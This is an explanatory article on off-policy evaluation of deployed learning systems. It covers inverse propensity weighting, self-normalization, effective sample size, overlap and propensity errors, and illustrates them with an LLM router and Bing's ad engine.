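# Off-policy evaluation of deployed learning systems: importance sampling and confidence intervals

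## The question, and the terms needed to state it

Off-policy evaluation uses statistical methods to estimate how well a decision-making system would have performed under a different rule, based on records of what happened under the rule it followed. The methods suit software that makes the same kind of choice many times a day, such as which advertisement to place on a search page or which language model should answer a request, and logs the results. The central technique weights each record by the inverse of its chance of entering the sample. Survey statisticians were already using it in 1952, and *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2014) credits it to a paper from that year.

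In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013) put the question in the form used here while working on the ad placement engine of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Suppose an engineer has a scoring model M in service and a candidate replacement M*. They ask how the system would have performed if M* had been used instead of M while the data were collected. The question is counterfactual, because M* never ran, and it concerns the users, queries and advertisers of that past period. The answer indicates how the system will perform with M* next month only to the extent that next month resembles the period in the log. The engineer can also specify what stays fixed, for example that users and advertisers do not react to the change (a form of the isolation assumption, which a later section discusses).

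### The terms, on one small system

A router is a service that sends each request it receives to either a small, cheap language model or a large, expensive one. The user then marks the answer as helpful or not. The *context* is the information available to the router when it acts, in this example the request and whether it looks easy or hard. The *action* is the choice of model. The *outcome*, called the "reward" in much of the literature, is the user's mark, 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful.

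A *policy* is a rule that gives each action a probability in each context. Suppose the router has been sending easy requests to the large model with probability 0.2 and hard ones with probability 0.9. This rule was running when the log was recorded, so it is the *logging policy*. The company is considering sending every request to the large model, which would be the *target policy*. The *propensity* of a logged record is the probability that the logging policy gave to the recorded action, so a hard request sent to the large model has propensity 0.9 and an easy one has propensity 0.2.

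The *value* of a policy is the average outcome it would produce. With $x$ for the context, $a$ for the action, $y$ for the outcome and $\pi$ for the policy,

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}[\,y\mid x,a\,].$$

The value of a policy is the average outcome of the actions it picks, taken over contexts and over the policy's choices in each context. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) use the same definition in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* for a streaming service that fills one slot on a home page. The value is hard to estimate because, as Dudík and colleagues stress, the log records the outcome of the action the system took but not the outcomes that other actions would have had.

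### Why not simply run the alternative?

A company should often compare a new version of its system with the present one by running an A/B test. It assigns users or requests at random to one of the two versions, then subtracts one group's average outcome from the other's. Because the assignment is random, the groups have no other systematic difference, even in things nobody recorded. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, calls such tests the gold standard, but also "notoriously expensive".

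A live test requires a complete implementation of each proposed change, and it also takes time. Bottou and colleagues wrote in 2013 that each experiment took a couple of months. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on industry practice, gives a range from 3 days to 3 months, depending heavily on how people use the product. According to the *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025), the shopping platform Taobao tested a new recommender for two weeks with 1% of its traffic in each group.

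Traffic is limited too. Most updates to a mature system are small, and small differences take large samples to detect. With the usual error rates, a test needs about three million page views in each group to detect a rise in click rate from 5.00% to 5.05%. The largest platforms still run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 tests a year, according to *Evaluating for the long term*, but they have more ideas than they can test. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), who work on ad ranking at Meta, describe estimates from logs as a filter for choosing which candidates to test live. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes the same process for recommenders. Filtering also spares users some bad versions. On this view, the final decision still rests on the live test.

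### Why a plain comparison of the log misleads

The router's log already contains thousands of answers from the large model, so it is tempting to average their outcomes and stop there. Suppose that the log holds 10,000 requests, half of them easy, with these (invented) results:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 90% helpful (3,600 of 4,000) | 95% helpful (950 of 1,000) |
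| Hard requests | 40% helpful (200 of 500) | 60% helpful (2,700 of 4,500) |
| All requests | 84% helpful (3,800 of 4,500) | 66% helpful (3,650 of 5,500) |

The large model does better on both easy and hard requests, but it looks far worse overall because the router sent it most of the hard ones. If it had received every request, 77.5% of answers would have been helpful (the average of 95% and 60%), compared with the 74.5% that the service achieved. A manager who read only the bottom row would wrongly have switched the large model off. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) warn of this error in routing. Difficulty is a *confounder* here because it influences both the action and the outcome, which creates an association between them that the action did not cause.

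In a real case at Bing, Bottou and colleagues were considering changing the model that predicts clicks on the second ad of a results page so that it would also use the top ad's predicted click rate. They drew two groups of 2,000 pages from three hours of traffic and counted clicks on the second ad. The top ad's predicted click rate was below 15% in one group and 15% or more in the other.

| Predicted click rate of top ad | All pages | Pages where the second ad's own prediction was low | Pages where it was high |
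|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 6.2% (124 of 2,000) | 5.1% (92 of 1,823) | 18.1% (32 of 176) |
| 15% or more | 7.5% (149 of 2,000) | 4.8% (71 of 1,500) | 15.6% (78 of 500) |

(The published counts in the first row add up to 1,999.) Overall, a strong top ad seems to go with more clicks on the ad below it. When the pages are split by the second ad's predicted click rate, the order reverses in both columns, which is called Simpson's paradox. This happens because 25% of the pages with a strong top ad also had a second ad with a high predicted click rate, against 9% of the others. The likely common cause is the user's intention. Someone who wants to buy something types a commercial query, and commercial queries raise both the predicted click rates and the clicks for every ad on the page.

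The table is more useful as a warning about confounding than as evidence about the ads. The counts are so small that each of the three differences is less than twice its standard error, so any of them could be due to chance. Splitting the pages doesn't settle which ad is better either, because an unrecorded confounder could reverse the order again. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives an example where this is a real concern, in which users choose their own language model. A user who likes concise prose picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly, and the log may not record that preference.

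The router is in a better position. Its code made every choice using context that the log contains and probabilities that the company knows. Among hard requests, and likewise among easy ones, only a random draw decided which model answered. The log therefore contains two small randomized experiments with groups of unequal size, and off-policy evaluation is largely a way to combine the results of such experiments.

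### Three ways to use old data

*Replay* runs the new version on the old inputs and measures the output. Engineers usually test an image classifier this way, by running the new classifier on a set of labelled pictures and counting the mistakes. Replay works there because the engineers know every mechanism that connects the change to the measurement. They do not know every such mechanism for the router. They can send an old request to the large model today and get an answer, but they cannot get the mark that the user would have given it.

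Replay is sound for single requests when an answer key takes the place of the user, as Gonuguntla (2026) accepts in *The Replay Gap*. It breaks down for agents, in which a language model takes many steps and each step changes what the model sees next. When Gonuguntla switched coding agents from a smaller model to a larger one early in a task, only 3% of the remaining logged steps matched the live run before the two diverged. But only 27% matched when the smaller model continued, so most of that mismatch was noise in the computing set-up. Switches from the larger model to the smaller give cleaner evidence. After an early switch, 8% of the remaining steps matched, compared with 74% when the larger model continued.

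*Prediction* fills the gap with a model, fitted to the log, that estimates the outcome from context and action. The analyst averages the model's predictions for the actions that the target policy would have taken. The literature calls this the direct method. Malmir and colleagues start from it because it needs no propensities. At Meta, an ad passes through auctions, filters and business rules before anyone sees it, and no single step has a well-defined probability to log. They use the term "replay" for running a candidate policy on logged contexts, but a fitted model supplies the clicks, so their method counts as prediction here. The direct method's weakness is bias, because the model learns most about the actions that the logging policy favoured, and the target policy may favour others. More data of the same kind may not reduce this bias.

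*Reweighting* keeps the logged outcomes as they are and changes how much each one counts. Bottou and colleagues introduce it with a medical trial that splits patients equally between treatments A and B, with success rates $Y_A$ and $Y_B$. If a share $p$ of the patients had received A, the overall success rate would have been about $pY_A+(1-p)Y_B$. This estimate doesn't require knowing how either treatment works. The general method weights each record by the probability of its action under the target policy divided by its propensity. The next section derives it.

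Reweighting lets the analyst evaluate a change without modeling the steps that stay the same. In the ad engine, a query leads to a set of eligible ads, then to bids, scores, a layout, prices and finally clicks. If only the scoring changes, the probabilities of all the other steps are the same under the old system and the new, so they cancel out of the ratio. The analyst needs only the old and new probabilities of the logged scores. Replay would need a full account of every step from the scores onward, including how people decide to click. However, reweighting works only if the logging policy randomized, and rare actions carry large weights that make the estimate noisy.

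### Averages and single cases

The word "counterfactual" can refer to two quantities. The one at issue here is the value of a policy, which is an average over many requests and can be checked with a randomized experiment. The other is the outcome that one particular request would have had if the system had acted differently. For example, if a hard request went to the small model and the user marked the answer unhelpful, we might ask whether the large model would have done better *on that request*.

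The averages don't determine how many of the small model's failures the large model would have rescued. Suppose that, of 100 hard requests, the small model satisfies 40 and the large model 60. If the large model succeeds wherever the small one does and on 20 others, it would have rescued 20 of the small model's 60 failures, or one third. If it instead succeeds on exactly the 60 requests where the small model fails, it would have rescued all of them. An experiment that shows each request to only one model cannot distinguish these cases. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that such data confine the answer to a range, here from one third to 1, and that the range cannot be narrowed without further assumptions. One sufficient assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the large model never fails on a request that the small one would have satisfied. The answer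 is then exactly one third. But De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, observes that most statements about single cases cannot be tested empirically.

The terminology can mislead, because *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) uses nearly the same name for a method that concerns individual cases. The method picks out patients whose course might have differed under another treatment policy, so that doctors can review them. It relies on an assumption that data cannot test. Estimates of a policy's average value need no such assumption, and the average is usually what matters when deciding whether to deploy a policy.

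### What a confidence interval promises

An estimate from a log is of little use without a measure of its likely error. Reweighting the router's log gives an estimate of 77.5% for the policy of sending every request to the large model, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74.7% to 80.3%. If the company had run that policy on 10,000 requests, the interval would have been less than a third as wide. The extra width comes from using records made under another policy.

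The 95% describes the procedure that produced the interval. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, following the statistician Jerzy Neyman, defines a 95% procedure as one whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, whatever that value is. The frequency with which a procedure's intervals contain the true value is its *coverage*. The interval from 74.7% to 80.3% either contains the true value or does not, and the definition does not justify saying that it does so with 95% probability. That claim would need a prior distribution, which is an assumption about which values were plausible before the data arrived. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of empirical studies, finds this misreading even among people with long research experience.

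A second limit matters more for logged data. The guide *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that the guarantee holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct. The interval measures error from having a finite sample, not error from wrongly logged propensities or from a policy change that would have altered which requests users send. If the true propensity of easy requests at the large model had been 0.25 and the log recorded 0.2, the estimate would be too high. A log ten times as long would make the interval about a third as wide, but the estimate would still be too high by the same amount.

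## Estimating a policy's value by reweighting logged outcomes

The value of the target policy is an average over the actions that policy would choose, but the log contains actions that the logging policy chose. Importance sampling corrects for the difference by multiplying and dividing by the same probability. Let $\pi$ be the target policy, $\pi_0$ the logging policy, $p(x)$ the frequency of context $x$, and $r(x,a)$ the average outcome of action $a$ in that context. The importance weight $w(x,a)$ is $\pi(a\mid x)$ divided by $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, so

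$$V(\pi)=\sum_x p(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,r(x,a)=\sum_x p(x)\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,w(x,a)\,r(x,a).$$

The last expression is an average over contexts and actions as they occur under the logging policy. A log of $n$ records is a sample from exactly this distribution, so the estimate is the average of outcome times weight:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,y_i,\qquad w_i=w(x_i,a_i).$$

Much of the literature calls this inverse propensity scoring, or IPS.

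The estimate is *unbiased*, which means that its average over many hypothetical logs equals the true value. To prove this, take one record with context $x$. The logging policy picks action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, and the expected outcome is then $r(x,a)$. The weight has that same probability in its denominator, so the two cancel, and the expected value of $wy$ in this context is

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,w(x,a)\,r(x,a)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,r(x,a),$$

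which is the target policy's value in that context. Averaging over contexts gives $V(\pi)$. Every record has this same expectation, so the mean of $n$ records has it too. The proof needs no model of how outcomes arise. It does need overlap, because the cancellation fails if $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ is zero for an action that the target policy might take.

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this kind of reweighting in 1952 for surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others. If a survey visits one household in two in a city centre and one in ten in the suburbs, each suburban household in the sample stands for ten, so the statistician divides its answer by 0.1, its chance of selection. Similarly, each logged request has one potential outcome for each action, and the logging policy samples one of them with a known probability. The analyst divides the observed outcome by that probability,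 then multiplies it by the target policy's probability of choosing the same action, to estimate the average outcome under the target policy.

### Changing one step of a larger system

In a system with many steps, the steps that stay the same cancel out of the weight, as the previous section noted for Bing's ad engine. Bottou and colleagues show this by writing the probability of everything that happens on one page of search results as a product with a factor for each step:

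$$P(\omega)=P(u,v)\,P(x\mid u)\,P(a\mid x,v)\,P(b\mid x,v)\,P(q\mid x,a)\,P(s\mid a,q,b)\,P(c\mid a,q,b)\,P(y\mid s,u)\,P(z\mid y,c).$$

In this formula $u$ is the user's intention, $v$ the stock of ads, $x$ the query, $a$ the set of eligible ads (not the action), $b$ the bids, $q$ the scores, $s$ the layout, $c$ the prices, $y$ the clicks and $z$ the revenue, while $\omega$ stands for all of them together. A new scoring model replaces only $P(q\mid x,a)$, with some $P^*(q\mid x,a)$, so the weight reduces to

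$$w=\frac{P^*(\omega)}{P(\omega)}=\frac{P^*(q\mid x,a)}{P(q\mid x,a)}.$$

Even the user's intention, which no log records, drops out.

The action can also be a number on a continuous scale. Bing's ad engine uses reserves, which are the minimum scores ads need to appear above the search results. For one experiment, the engineers multiplied all the reserves on a page by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 on 95% of pages. To estimate what would have happened with reserves 10% higher on average, the analyst weights each page by the probability density of its multiplier under the shifted distribution divided by the density under the original one. A page with a multiplier of 1.2 gets a weight of about 1.21, and a page with a multiplier of 0.8 gets about 0.79. The analyst can use the same log to estimate the effect of a 5% rise or a 10% cut by recomputing only the weights.

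### A worked example

Suppose a router has logged 1,000 requests. For each one, it took action A with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1, regardless of the request. The target policy would take each action with probability 0.5.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability under the target policy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Importance weight | 0.556 | 5 |
| Logged requests | 900 | 100 |
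| Successes | 540 (60%) | 80 (80%) |
| Successes times weight | 300 | 400 |

The estimate is (300 + 400) / 1,000 = 0.70, which is the expected success rate of a policy that splits its choices evenly between an action that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 80% of the time. The logging policy succeeded 62% of the time.

When the records are independent, the variance of the estimate is

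$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbb{E}[w^2y^2]-V(\pi)^2\right),$$

with the expectation taken under the logging policy. In the example $\mathbb{E}[w^2y^2]$ is 2.167, so the variance is (2.167 − 0.49) / 1,000 and the standard error, its square root, is 0.041. If the target policy itself had handled the 1,000 requests, the standard error would have been 0.0145. The log would have to be eight times as long to give the same precision.

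It helps to know where the extra variance comes from. A formula in Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, splits it into three parts:

$$n\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat V)=\mathbb{E}[w^2\sigma^2(x,a)]+\mathrm{Var}_x[V(\pi\mid x)]+\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_a[w\,r(x,a)].$$

The terms measure, in order, the noise in outcomes, the differences between contexts, and the randomness in the logging policy's choice of action. Here $\sigma^2(x,a)$ is the variance of the outcome of action $a$ in context $x$. The example has only one kind of context, so the middle term is zero. Outcome noise contributes 0.467 and the choice of action 1.21, so about 72% of the variance comes from random variation in how often the router picked B.

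The variance grows quickly as propensities shrink. When the target policy always takes one particular action, the random choice of the logged action adds $y^2(1/p-1)$ to the variance for a record with outcome $y$ and propensity $p$ (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2014, *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*). For a successful outcome ($y=1$), this term is 1 at a propensity of 1/2, 9 at 1/10 and 99 at 1/100.

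### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Another run of the same router might have produced 110 B records instead of 100, a chance variation of about one standard deviation. With unchanged success rates, the estimate would rise from 0.70 to 0.737, although nothing about A or B is different. The sum of the weights would rise too, from 1,000 to 1,044. The *self-normalized* estimator uses this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

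$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iy_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

For the log with 110 B records it gives 0.705. For the original log it gives 0.70, the same as the plain estimate, but with a standard error of about 0.022 instead of 0.041. The analyst can compute that standard error from the log with an approximation that Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, use for large samples:

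$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\,(y_i-\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}})^2}}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

This ratio estimate is slightly biased, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. In the example, the bias is about −0.0002, a hundredth of the standard error, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

Swaminathan and Joachims describe two problems with the plain estimate. First, it can fall outside the range of possible outcomes. In a log of ten requests, three successes with B would give an estimated success rate of at least 1.5. Second, adding a constant to every outcome may not change the estimate by that constant. In the log with 110 B records, the plain estimates of the success and failure rates are 0.737 and 0.308, which add up to more than 1. A self-normalized estimate has neither problem because it is a weighted average of the logged outcomes.

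The way an analyst codes the outcome even affects the precision of the plain estimate. Estimating the failure rate in the example and subtracting it from 1 gives a standard error of 0.023, not 0.041. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, explain self-normalization along these lines. Take any fixed number $\beta$, subtract it from every outcome before weighting, and add it back at the end:

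$$\hat V_\beta=\beta+\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,(y_i-\beta).$$

This estimate is unbiased for every $\beta$, because the weights have expected value 1. The plain estimate has $\beta=0$. In large samples, the self-normalized estimate behaves as if $\beta$ were the policy's true value, here 0.70. The weights then multiply each outcome's difference from 0.70 instead of the outcome itself, which reduces the part of the variance due to the choice of action from 1.21 to 0.028.

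Jeunen and Gupta prove that the variance is smallest at $\beta^*=\mathrm{Cov}(w,wy)/\mathrm{Var}(w)$. This number is rarely the true value. They argue that analysts should estimate it from the log instead of using self-normalization by default. In the example, $\beta^*$ is 0.825, and using it lowers the standard error only from 0.0222 to 0.0216. The gain is larger when the policies differ more. However, the theorem concerns large samples with bounded weights, and Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalization convenient for very small logs.

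Self-normalization can also make the estimate less accurate. Suppose A succeeded 80% of the time and B only 10%, with the same probabilities as before. The plain standard error would then be 0.016 and the self-normalized one 0.025. On average, an A record adds 0.556 × 0.8 = 0.44 to the weighted sum and a B record 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the plain estimate hardly depends on how many B records the log contains. The sum of the weights does depend on that number, so dividing by it adds noise. In simulations in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023), self-normalization reduced the error in settings with very large weights, made no real difference in others, and slightly increased the error in some.

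Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning suggests dividing by the sum of the weights. Bottou and colleagues reply with a more serious objection, that this gives erroneous results when the log leaves some areas poorly explored. Suppose the router in the original example takes B only once in 10,000 requests. About nine in ten logs of 1,000 requests will then contain no B record. Every weight in such a log is about 0.5, and A succeeds 60% of the time, so the plain estimate is about 0.30 and the self-normalized estimate is about 0.60, while the true value is 0.70.

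The plain estimate of 0.30 correctly measures what A contributes to the target policy's value, even though it looks worse here. Using the self-normalized estimate amounts to filling in the missing half by assuming that B does as well as A. That estimate would still be 0.60 if B always failed and the true value were 0.30. People are unlikely to question it because 0.60 is a believable success rate.

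The plain estimate is also unusable in this setting, even though it is unbiased. When a log does occasionally contain a B record, that record has a weight of 5,000. If it is a success, it adds 5 to the estimate, although the true value cannot exceed 1. The estimates that are too low and those that are far too high average out over many logs, but this doesn't help a company that has only one log.

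### Effective sample size

An analyst needs some way to notice that a few records carry the whole estimate. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single record far outweighs the rest. In the worked example it is $1{,}000^2/2{,}778=360$. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the number of records collected under the target policy that would give an estimate as good as the self-normalized one.

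That interpretation is approximate. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) reconstructs the derivation, which starts from the ratio of two variances and reaches $n/(1+\mathrm{Var}(w))$ only after several approximations, one of which removes the outcome from the formula. In the worked example, the self-normalized estimate actually has the same variance as an estimate from about 425 records collected under the target policy, and the plain estimate matches about 125. In the variant where A succeeds 80% of the time and B 10%, the plain estimate matches about 918 records, yet the effective sample size is still 360 because the weights haven't changed. The same log can therefore be good for estimating clicks, for example, but poor for estimating revenue.

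Elvira and colleagues consider it a major defect that the measure never falls below 1 and so cannot detect an estimator with infinite variance. The measure can also reach its maximum on a useless log. If the router chooses B once in 10,000 requests and a log of 1,000 records contains no B record, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 1,000. The formula uses only the weights in the log, so it misses the large weights that B records would have.

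A low effective sample size is much more informative than a high one. Very low values occur in current work, and they are common when a policy makes several decisions about the same person and the analyst multiplies the weights together. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) reports effective sample sizes between 1.0 and 2.1 for four candidate policies on a test set of 500 patients. For one of these policies, a single patient had 499.9 of the total weight of 500. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, reports an effective sample size of 93.6 from the records of 44,894 patients.

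There is no agreed minimum effective sample size. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) follows the statistician Art Owen in rejecting an estimate when the effective sample size is below 1% of the records. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* cites 10%. The router's 36% passes both thresholds, though its plain standard error is almost three times what a live run would have given. A threshold is better used to discard bad estimates than to justify trusting the others.

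In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) reweighted logged language-model responses to 4,961 prompts to compare five policies. The raw effective sample sizes were below 1% of the log for some policies. Smoothing the weights raised them above 80%, but the resulting estimates ordered pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, no better than guessing. They attribute this to poor overlap, since only 19% to 49% of the logged responses were of a kind typical of the target policy. Inaccurate probabilities may also have contributed. A copy of the logging policy should have had equal weights, and so an effective sample size of 100%, but its raw figure was 26%. Smoothing makes weights more equal by design, so a high effective sample size afterwards is little evidence that the log is suitable for evaluating the target policy.

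### Whether the weights average to one

The other standard check is whether the average weight is close to 1. It should be for any target policy, if the propensities are right and overlap holds. This follows from the derivation at the start of this section, because if every outcome is 1, every policy has a value of 1 and the estimate is the average weight.

How close the average weight should be to 1 depends on the spread of the weights. In the worked example its standard error is 0.042, so an average between about 0.92 and 1.08 is unremarkable. The log without B records has an average weight of 0.5, which reveals the gap that the effective sample size does not show. Checking the average weight also catches many logging errors. If the system had recorded propensities of 0.8 and 0.2 when the true ones were 0.9 and 0.1, the average weight would be about 0.81, ten of its standard errors below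 1.

In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier and colleagues (2016) applied the check to over 100 million ad displays from the advertising company Criteo, whose system chose the products in each banner partly at random. Their target policies mixed the logging policy with a purely random one. As the random share grew, the average weight fell. For the purely random policy, it was 0.982 on banners with one product and 0.931 on banners with two, and both 99% confidence intervals excluded 1. The logging policy gave every banner some chance, so the average was probably low because the log lacked most of the rarest banners, which have enormous weights. The average inverse propensity was 12 for banners with one product and 3.5 billion for banners with six. The researchers warned that the self-normalized estimate can "fail catastrophically" in such conditions, and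 limited their benchmark to banners with one product.

An average weight of 1 does not show that the propensities are right, because errors can cancel. In the previous section, the small model satisfied 90% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones, and the large model satisfied 95% and 60%. Suppose half the requests are easy, and the router sends 2% of easy requests and 18% of hard ones to the large model, but the log always records the large model's propensity as 0.1. For a policy that picks a model by coin flip, the average weight is still 1 in expectation, but the estimated value is about 65% when the true value is about 71%, because the large model's logged results come mostly from hard requests.

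Checking the easy and hard requests separately would expose this error. Li and colleagues compare how often each action appears in the log with how often it should appear according to the logged propensities, and say that such tests catch only some problems. *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (2026) recommends grouping records by logged propensity and making the same comparison within each group. That can reveal severe errors but cannot prove that the log is correct. It would miss the error in this example because every request has the same logged propensity. Li and colleagues also describe a stronger safeguard, storing the random number generator's seed with every decision so that an engineer can rerun each draw and confirm that the recorded probabilities produce the recorded action.

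## The conditions under which the estimate is valid

The proof that reweighting is unbiased relies on four assumptions. The logging policy can take every action that the target policy might take, and the log records the true propensities. Nothing outside the recorded context influences both the action and the outcome, and the records are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

### Overlap

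Overlap requires that $\pi_0(a\mid x)>0$ whenever $\pi(a\mid x)>0$, for every context $x$ that occurs. This condition depends on both policies, so the same log may be suitable for evaluating one target policy but not another.

Suppose the router in the running example never takes B. The plain estimate is then about 0.30 and the self-normalized one about 0.60, while the true value is 0.70. The expected error of the plain estimate is

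$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V(\pi)]-V(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid x)=0}\pi(a\mid x)\,r(x,a),$$

which Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, prove for rankings. The estimate counts the outcomes of unlogged actions as zero. In the example, B has probability 0.5 and succeeds 80% of the time, so 0.40 is missing. If outcomes cannot be negative, the error is always downward. An analyst who compares several candidates this way will therefore favour those that resemble the logging policy.

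The problem is easy to detect if the system logs the probability of every available action in each context, because the analyst can then add up the probability that the target policy gives to actions the logging policy never takes. If the system logs only the chosen action's propensity, an average importance weight well below 1 is a warning, but it doesn't show whether the actions missing from the log were impossible under the logging policy or merely rare.

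The best remedy is to collect new data with some randomness in the choice of action. Bottou and colleagues treat this as part of the condition itself, since only deliberate randomization ensures that the probabilities are above zero. Randomization isn't always acceptable, because some ad placements are too slow to compute or are known to attract fraud. The analyst can also restrict the target policy to actions that the logging policy takes, but the estimate then describes the restricted policy rather than the original one.

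### Reporting a range

A third option is to report a range. In the example, A contributes 0.30 to the target policy's value. B handles the other half of the requests, and its unknown success rate lies between 0 and 1, so the value is between 0.30 and 0.80. More data of the same kind would make the 0.30 more precise but would not narrow the range. Statisticians call this *partial identification*, because the data and the assumptions limit the value to a range but do not determine it exactly.

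Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow the range by assuming that similar cases have similar average outcomes. Their main assumption is Lipschitz smoothness, under which the average outcomes of two cases differ by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between them. Suppose a router never sends requests shorter than 500 words to the large model, which satisfies 80% of users at 500 words. If the success rate changes by at most 5 percentage points per 100 words, it must be between 70% and 90% at 300 words, and between 60% and 100% at 100 words. Each logged case limits the possible average outcome at an unlogged point, and the tightest limits apply.

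Khan and colleagues write the highest and lowest possible values as solutions to two linear programs and find a formula that solves both. They prove that the resulting limits converge to the narrowest range consistent with the smoothness assumption. In two partly simulated examples, the limits contained the true value and were closer together than any limits available without that assumption.

Choosing $L$ is difficult. A proposed $L$ is too small if outcomes in the logged cases change faster than it allows, but logged cases can't show that it is large enough where there are no data. The width of the range is also roughly proportional to $L$, so an analyst should report the range for several values.

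### Logs from deterministic systems

Many production systems always make the same choice in the same context, so every propensity is 1 or 0, and overlap fails wherever the target policy would choose differently. The problem is worse for rankings because there are so many possible orders. Tanaka and colleagues give an example with three items, which can appear in six orders. The logging policy always shows the same order, and the target policy shows that order only 10% of the time, so the log has no data on the orders it shows the other 90% of the time. Reweighting each position separately, which is valid only if users judge each item regardless of the others, still leaves six of the nine combinations of item and position unlogged.

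Their solution uses the randomness of users. Even when the ranking is fixed, a user may or may not click on each item. Let $c_\pi(a\mid x)$ be the probability that a user with context $x$ clicks on item $a$ when policy $\pi$ chooses the ranking, and let $y_i(a)$ be what follows the click in record $i$, such as a purchase or viewing time, with zero for no click. The estimate is

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a\frac{c_\pi(a\mid x_i)}{c_{\pi_0}(a\mid x_i)}\,y_i(a).$$

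In the example, the third item has a 20% chance of a click under the logging policy and 48% under the target policy, which tends to place it higher. A purchase that follows a click on this item therefore gets a weight of 2.4.

The estimate is unbiased if every item that users might click on under the target policy has some chance of a click under the logging policy, and if the average result of a click does not depend on the rest of the ranking. The second condition is plausible for a shopper who judges a product on its own page, but less so for one who compares several products before buying.

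The method also needs the click probabilities, and the log doesn't provide all of them. It records how often users click on the third item at the bottom of the page, but not how often the same kind of user would click on it at the top, because those users never saw it there. A model has to extrapolate from other users or other items, so the method still relies on prediction, but for clicks instead of purchases. Tanaka and colleagues show that the bias depends on errors in the ratio of the two click probabilities. If the outcome of interest is the click itself, the estimate is little more than the click model's prediction.

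In their simulations with fully deterministic logging, the method had a much smaller total error than the standard estimators, even when a small neural network estimated the click probabilities. It remained the most accurate when the result of a click could depend on the other items. But these simulations ranked six items in six positions, so every item appeared on every page and the first condition held by design. A second test used viewing records from the video app Kuaishou, with simulated clicks, ten items and six positions. When both policies were deterministic, some items that the target policy would show never appeared in the log. The method still had less error than the others, but its bias was no longer negligible.

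### Correct propensities

The recorded propensity must be the probability, given the recorded context, that the system took the action whose outcome was measured. If the log holds $q(a\mid x)$ when the true probability is $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, the expected estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)}{q(a\mid x)}\,r(x,a),$$

so the error multiplies each action's contribution by the true probability divided by the recorded one. The average weight exposes many such errors, but not those that cancel. If the logging policy changes during the period, each record needs the propensity in force when the system made that choice.

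When a system did not record propensities, an analyst can estimate them by fitting a model that predicts the action from the context. This works only if the model includes everything that influenced the choice. In the first section's log, the router sent 55% of requests to the large model, mostly hard ones. A fitted model that ignored difficulty would give every request a propensity of 0.55. The estimate for sending everything to the large model would then be 66%, the same as the plain average, instead of 77.5%. Checking the average weight would not reveal the error, because the 0.55 comes from the same records and makes the average exactly 1.

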